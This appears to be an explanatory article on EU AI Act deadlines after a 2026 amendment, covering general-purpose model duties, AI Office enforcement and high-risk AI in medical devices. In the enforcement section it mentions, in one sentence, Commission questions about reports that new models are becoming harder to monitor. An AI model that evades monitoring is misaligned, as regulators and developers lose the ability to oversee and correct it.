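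This solves the original timetable's problem with products first sold between August 2026 and August 2027. It also lets every product model launched between August 2027 and August 2028 stay outside the rules as long as its design remains essentially the same. A company with a product almost ready in early 2028 therefore has a good reason to launch it before August. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

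## What falls due in August 2027 under the amended law

Four deadlines still fall on 1 or 2 August 2027, but the high-risk rules for products no longer start that month.

| Date | Who must act | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission | Guidelines on meeting the AI Act and the product laws together |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission | Delegated acts limiting AI Act duties where product law protects people equally well |
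| 2 August 2027 | Member states | At least one national test environment for AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of older general-purpose models | Compliance with the AI Act's rules for such models |

### What providers of older models need

Only the deadline for older models, those on the EU market before 2 August 2025, binds companies. Article 111(3) sets this deadline, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the article's current wording.

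As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model needs:

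- technical documentation on how it built and tested the model, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- separate documentation for companies that build the model into their own products, so that they know what it can and cannot do
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of having their work used for training
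- a public summary of the training content
- a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

The Commission has published a template for the summary. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that providers of older models have until August 2027 to complete and publish it.

The most advanced models carry "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

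Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint an EU representative, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

### Models on either side of the line

OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out before August 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff for the extension, and Google released Gemini 3 that November.

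Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the clearest examples of older models that will still be available in 2027. Their developers published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can keep a copy and run it. Meta reported training the largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the systemic-risk threshold, so Meta cannot use the open-source exemptions for it. DeepSeek-R1 has a permissive licence and appears to fall below the threshold, so DeepSeek may need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

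A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Article 111(3) has no exception for models withdrawn before the deadline, but the AI Office would have little reason to pursue a company over a model that nobody can use.

### Training that a company cannot redo

Some of these duties concern decisions a company made years ago. Suppose a developer collected news articles in 2023 without checking whether the publishers had opted out, and kept poor records of what it collected. It can't fix this without retraining the model.

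In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials accept that providers of older models need not retrain them or make them "unlearn" material in three situations:

- The provider cannot redo what it did in the past.
- Some information about the training data is no longer available.
- Retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

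The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its training summary. The developer in the example could therefore keep offering its model, but would have to admit the gap publicly. Publishers could still sue, because the guidelines do not affect copyright law.

This is a sensible compromise, since retraining a large model just to fix its paperwork would be very expensive. Its weakness is that the provider is the first to judge what counts as a "disproportionate burden". The guidelines also aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the law more strictly. The guidelines offer no comparable relief from the safety duties, but it is less necessary there, because a company can test an old model for dangerous abilities without knowing everything in its training data.

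### When an update makes a new model

Companies keep changing their models after launch, so applying the August 2025 cutoff requires a rule for when a changed model counts as new. The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the main stage of training that builds its general abilities. It treats anything the same provider later develops from that model, before or after launch, as the same model. The Commission applies the August 2027 date to older models throughout this life.

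A company could therefore further train a model from early 2025 in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, except where the provider carries out a new large pre-training run. It also notes that earlier Commission working documents would have capped the provider's own changes at one third of the original training compute.

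That limit might have been the better rule. DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, and R1 was far better at mathematics. Under the Commission's approach, R1 and V3 would probably count as one model. But the loophole closes in August 2027, when every version has to comply.

The one-third limit still applies when a company modifies another company's model. The modifying company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. A company that exceeded the limit today would presumably have to comply at once, because its model would be new.

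### What the AI Office can enforce now

The rules for newer models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

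According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers where these are not enough. It also takes tips through a confidential whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules, both announced in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

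The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI labs. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them.

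*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to go further and use evaluations, fines and market removal where needed. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also point out that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Providers of older models, too, estimate their own training compute, and the Commission accepts a 30% error margin, so a model near the 10²⁵ threshold could fall on either side.

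For an older model, a missing training summary becomes a breach only on 2 August 2027. The AI Office can enforce the rules for these models from that date because it already has its powers. It had to wait a year to enforce them for newer models.

### Why following the code is not enough

The Commission encourages providers to show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code in 2025, and most providers of the most advanced models have signed it.

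If a company has signed the code, the AI Office concentrates on whether the company follows it, and may reduce a fine because of that commitment. A company that has not signed has to explain its own measures, for example by comparing them with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, so unless it changes its mind, it will have to explain its measures for Llama 3.1.

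Following the code of practice does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which the AI Act reserves for harmonised standards. The code is a temporary substitute until such standards exist for general-purpose models. A signatory can offer its adherence as evidence, but the AI Office does not have to assume that the company has met the law.

The 2026 amendment keeps the code in this modest role. It removes the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The EU reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary for a document with so little legal effect.

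### Which duties the Commission may limit

For products, August 2027 is mostly a deadline for the Commission. Under the new Article 2(13), it must adopt delegated acts by 2 August that limit some AI Act duties for high-risk AI in Section A products. The limits may concern Articles 9 to 15, on the system itself, and Articles 17 to 25, which range from quality management to the duties of importers and distributors. Two conditions apply:

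1. The product law has a requirement that protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act duty in question.
2. The limit does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

Tumour-detection software is an example of how the test might apply. Medical device law already requires importers to check that a device has its certification and labels, so the similar checks in the AI Act look like a good candidate. Article 10, on training data, is a poor candidate because medical device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

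Device makers must already have a quality management system, but Article 17 of the AI Act also requires procedures for collecting and labelling data. The Commission could remove the overlapping requirements and keep those on data, because Article 2(13) allows limits only "to the extent that" the product law offers equal protection.

The requirement to preserve overall protection matters because of the word "or" in the first condition. If that condition is read literally, a product law could pass it by protecting health as well as the AI Act does, even if it contains nothing on discrimination. The law should still fail the second condition if the limit would leave patients less protected against discrimination.

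Parliament and the Council have three months to object to these acts, and either can extend that period by three more. If the Commission adopts them on the last permitted day, a device maker might not know which duties still apply until February 2028. It would then have six months to meet them, and certifying a medical device can take longer than that.

Under the amendment, high-risk AI that meets the cybersecurity rules of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on connected products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This could help the maker of a connected toy, but not the maker of a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

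### Guidance and test environments

The guidelines due on 1 August 2027 should explain how to use three provisions that let a company combine its work under both laws: Article 8(2) on tests and paperwork, Article 9(10) on risk management and Article 17(3) on quality management. A device maker might learn, for instance, whether it can add the risk of biased results to its existing risk file or needs a separate one. The guidelines cannot remove any duties. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also issue guidance for companies on monitoring AI after sale.

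National regulatory sandboxes let companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision before they sell it. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other states. The AI Office may set up its own sandbox for the AI systems it supervises. Those systems do not include AI in regulated products, so a scanner maker would have to use a national sandbox. The amendment also lets makers of Section A products test high-risk AI in real conditions outside a sandbox, under safeguards.

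At a meeting in Brussels on 18 November, member states compared their work on sandboxes, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, also presented his approach to a blueprint due later that month. EUbusiness reported at the end of November that the blueprint proposes concentrating on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics. Many products in these sectors will contain high-risk AI, but only another amendment, not the blueprint, could change their deadlines.

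### Whether medical devices will stay in Section A

The Commission may be working out limits for a group of products that is about to leave the system. On 16 December 2025 it proposed revising the EU's law on medical devices and its law on laboratory tests, such as blood tests. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the proposal would move both laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B.

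If this happens, Articles 9 to 15 will no longer apply directly to tumour-detection software. The Commission would instead update the safety requirements in the device laws, taking the AI Act into account. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* expects common specifications to be important. The Article 2(13) power to limit duties would no longer matter for devices, because it covers only Section A.

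Parliament tried to make the same change through the 2026 amendment. According to Medical Device Network, it voted by a large majority on 26 March to move the device laws to Section B. The Council wanted both sets of rules to apply side by side and prevailed in the May negotiations. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that devices got the later deadline of August 2028 but, unlike machinery, were not exempted from direct application of the Act.

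The separate revision of the device laws was still pending in mid-2026. Parliament already supports the move, so the Council is the likelier obstacle. It would have to accept a change it had just refused, though it might be more willing to do so in a law written specifically for devices.

After the May deal, the manufacturers' trade association MedTech Europe (2026) told its members, "We fought for a single, coherent framework, and we did not get it." It now calls the revision the "critical vehicle" for its concerns. In a statement that June, it argued that putting the AI requirements into device law would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping standards high.

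A commentator quoted by Medical Device Network welcomes the move but expects a "disorderly transition" before the benefits arrive. A company that is currently designing a scanner has to prepare for the AI Act's requirements in August 2028, even though different ones may replace them.

Patients could lose protections beyond the requirements on manufacturers. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI, including hospitals, to assign competent people to oversee it and to keep its logs. Almost none of the Act applies to Section B products, so these duties would also disappear unless lawmakers put them in other legislation. As with machinery, there could also be a gap before the replacement rules exist.

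Two overlapping laws do create extra work, as the industry says. Article 2(13) was designed to remove that overlap while keeping the protections that device law lacks, but the Commission has not had time to show whether it works. Lawmakers would do better to see the delegated acts before deciding on the move.

### A scanner first sold in June 2028

Until lawmakers change Annex I, device makers also have to understand the exemption for products already on sale. Suppose a company sells a hospital scanner with built-in AI that looks for tumours. Under Article 111(2), as explained in Recital 39 of the amendment, the timeline would be as follows.

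| Date | What happens | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | The company sells the first unit in the EU | The high-risk rules do not apply yet |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start | The scanner model is exempt |
| 2029 | The company sells identical units | These are exempt too |
| 2030 | The company significantly changes the AI's design | The changed scanner must comply in full, including a new conformity assessment |

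The relevant date is when that type and model was first lawfully sold in the EU. A sale in the United States would not count. If a competitor launched a very similar scanner in September 2028, every unit of it would have to comply.

The hardest question is which changes are significant. Recital 39 refers to a design that "remains unchanged", but Article 111(2), which is binding, ends the exemption only after "significant changes". Fixing a display error should therefore not end the exemption, but training the AI to estimate how aggressive a tumour is almost certainly would, because it gives the scanner a new medical purpose.

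Retraining the same detector on more scans is harder to classify. The original AI Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. The exempt scanner has never been assessed under the AI Act, so there is no earlier plan to compare the change with.

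Sales to the public sector are less secure, because systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. The AI Act does not define "public authorities", so it is unclear whether the term includes public hospitals. If it does, the exemption would last only two years for much of the scanner's European market.

Older general-purpose models have no lasting exemption of this kind. Meta, for example, must bring Llama 3.1 into compliance by August 2027 even if it never modifies the model again.

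The product exemption, by contrast, gives the scanner's maker a reason not to change its AI. If the company learns in 2029 that retraining would help the detector find more tumours, it has to weigh that improvement against the cost of full compliance. Device law would still require it to correct a dangerous fault, but not to improve a detector that is already safe.
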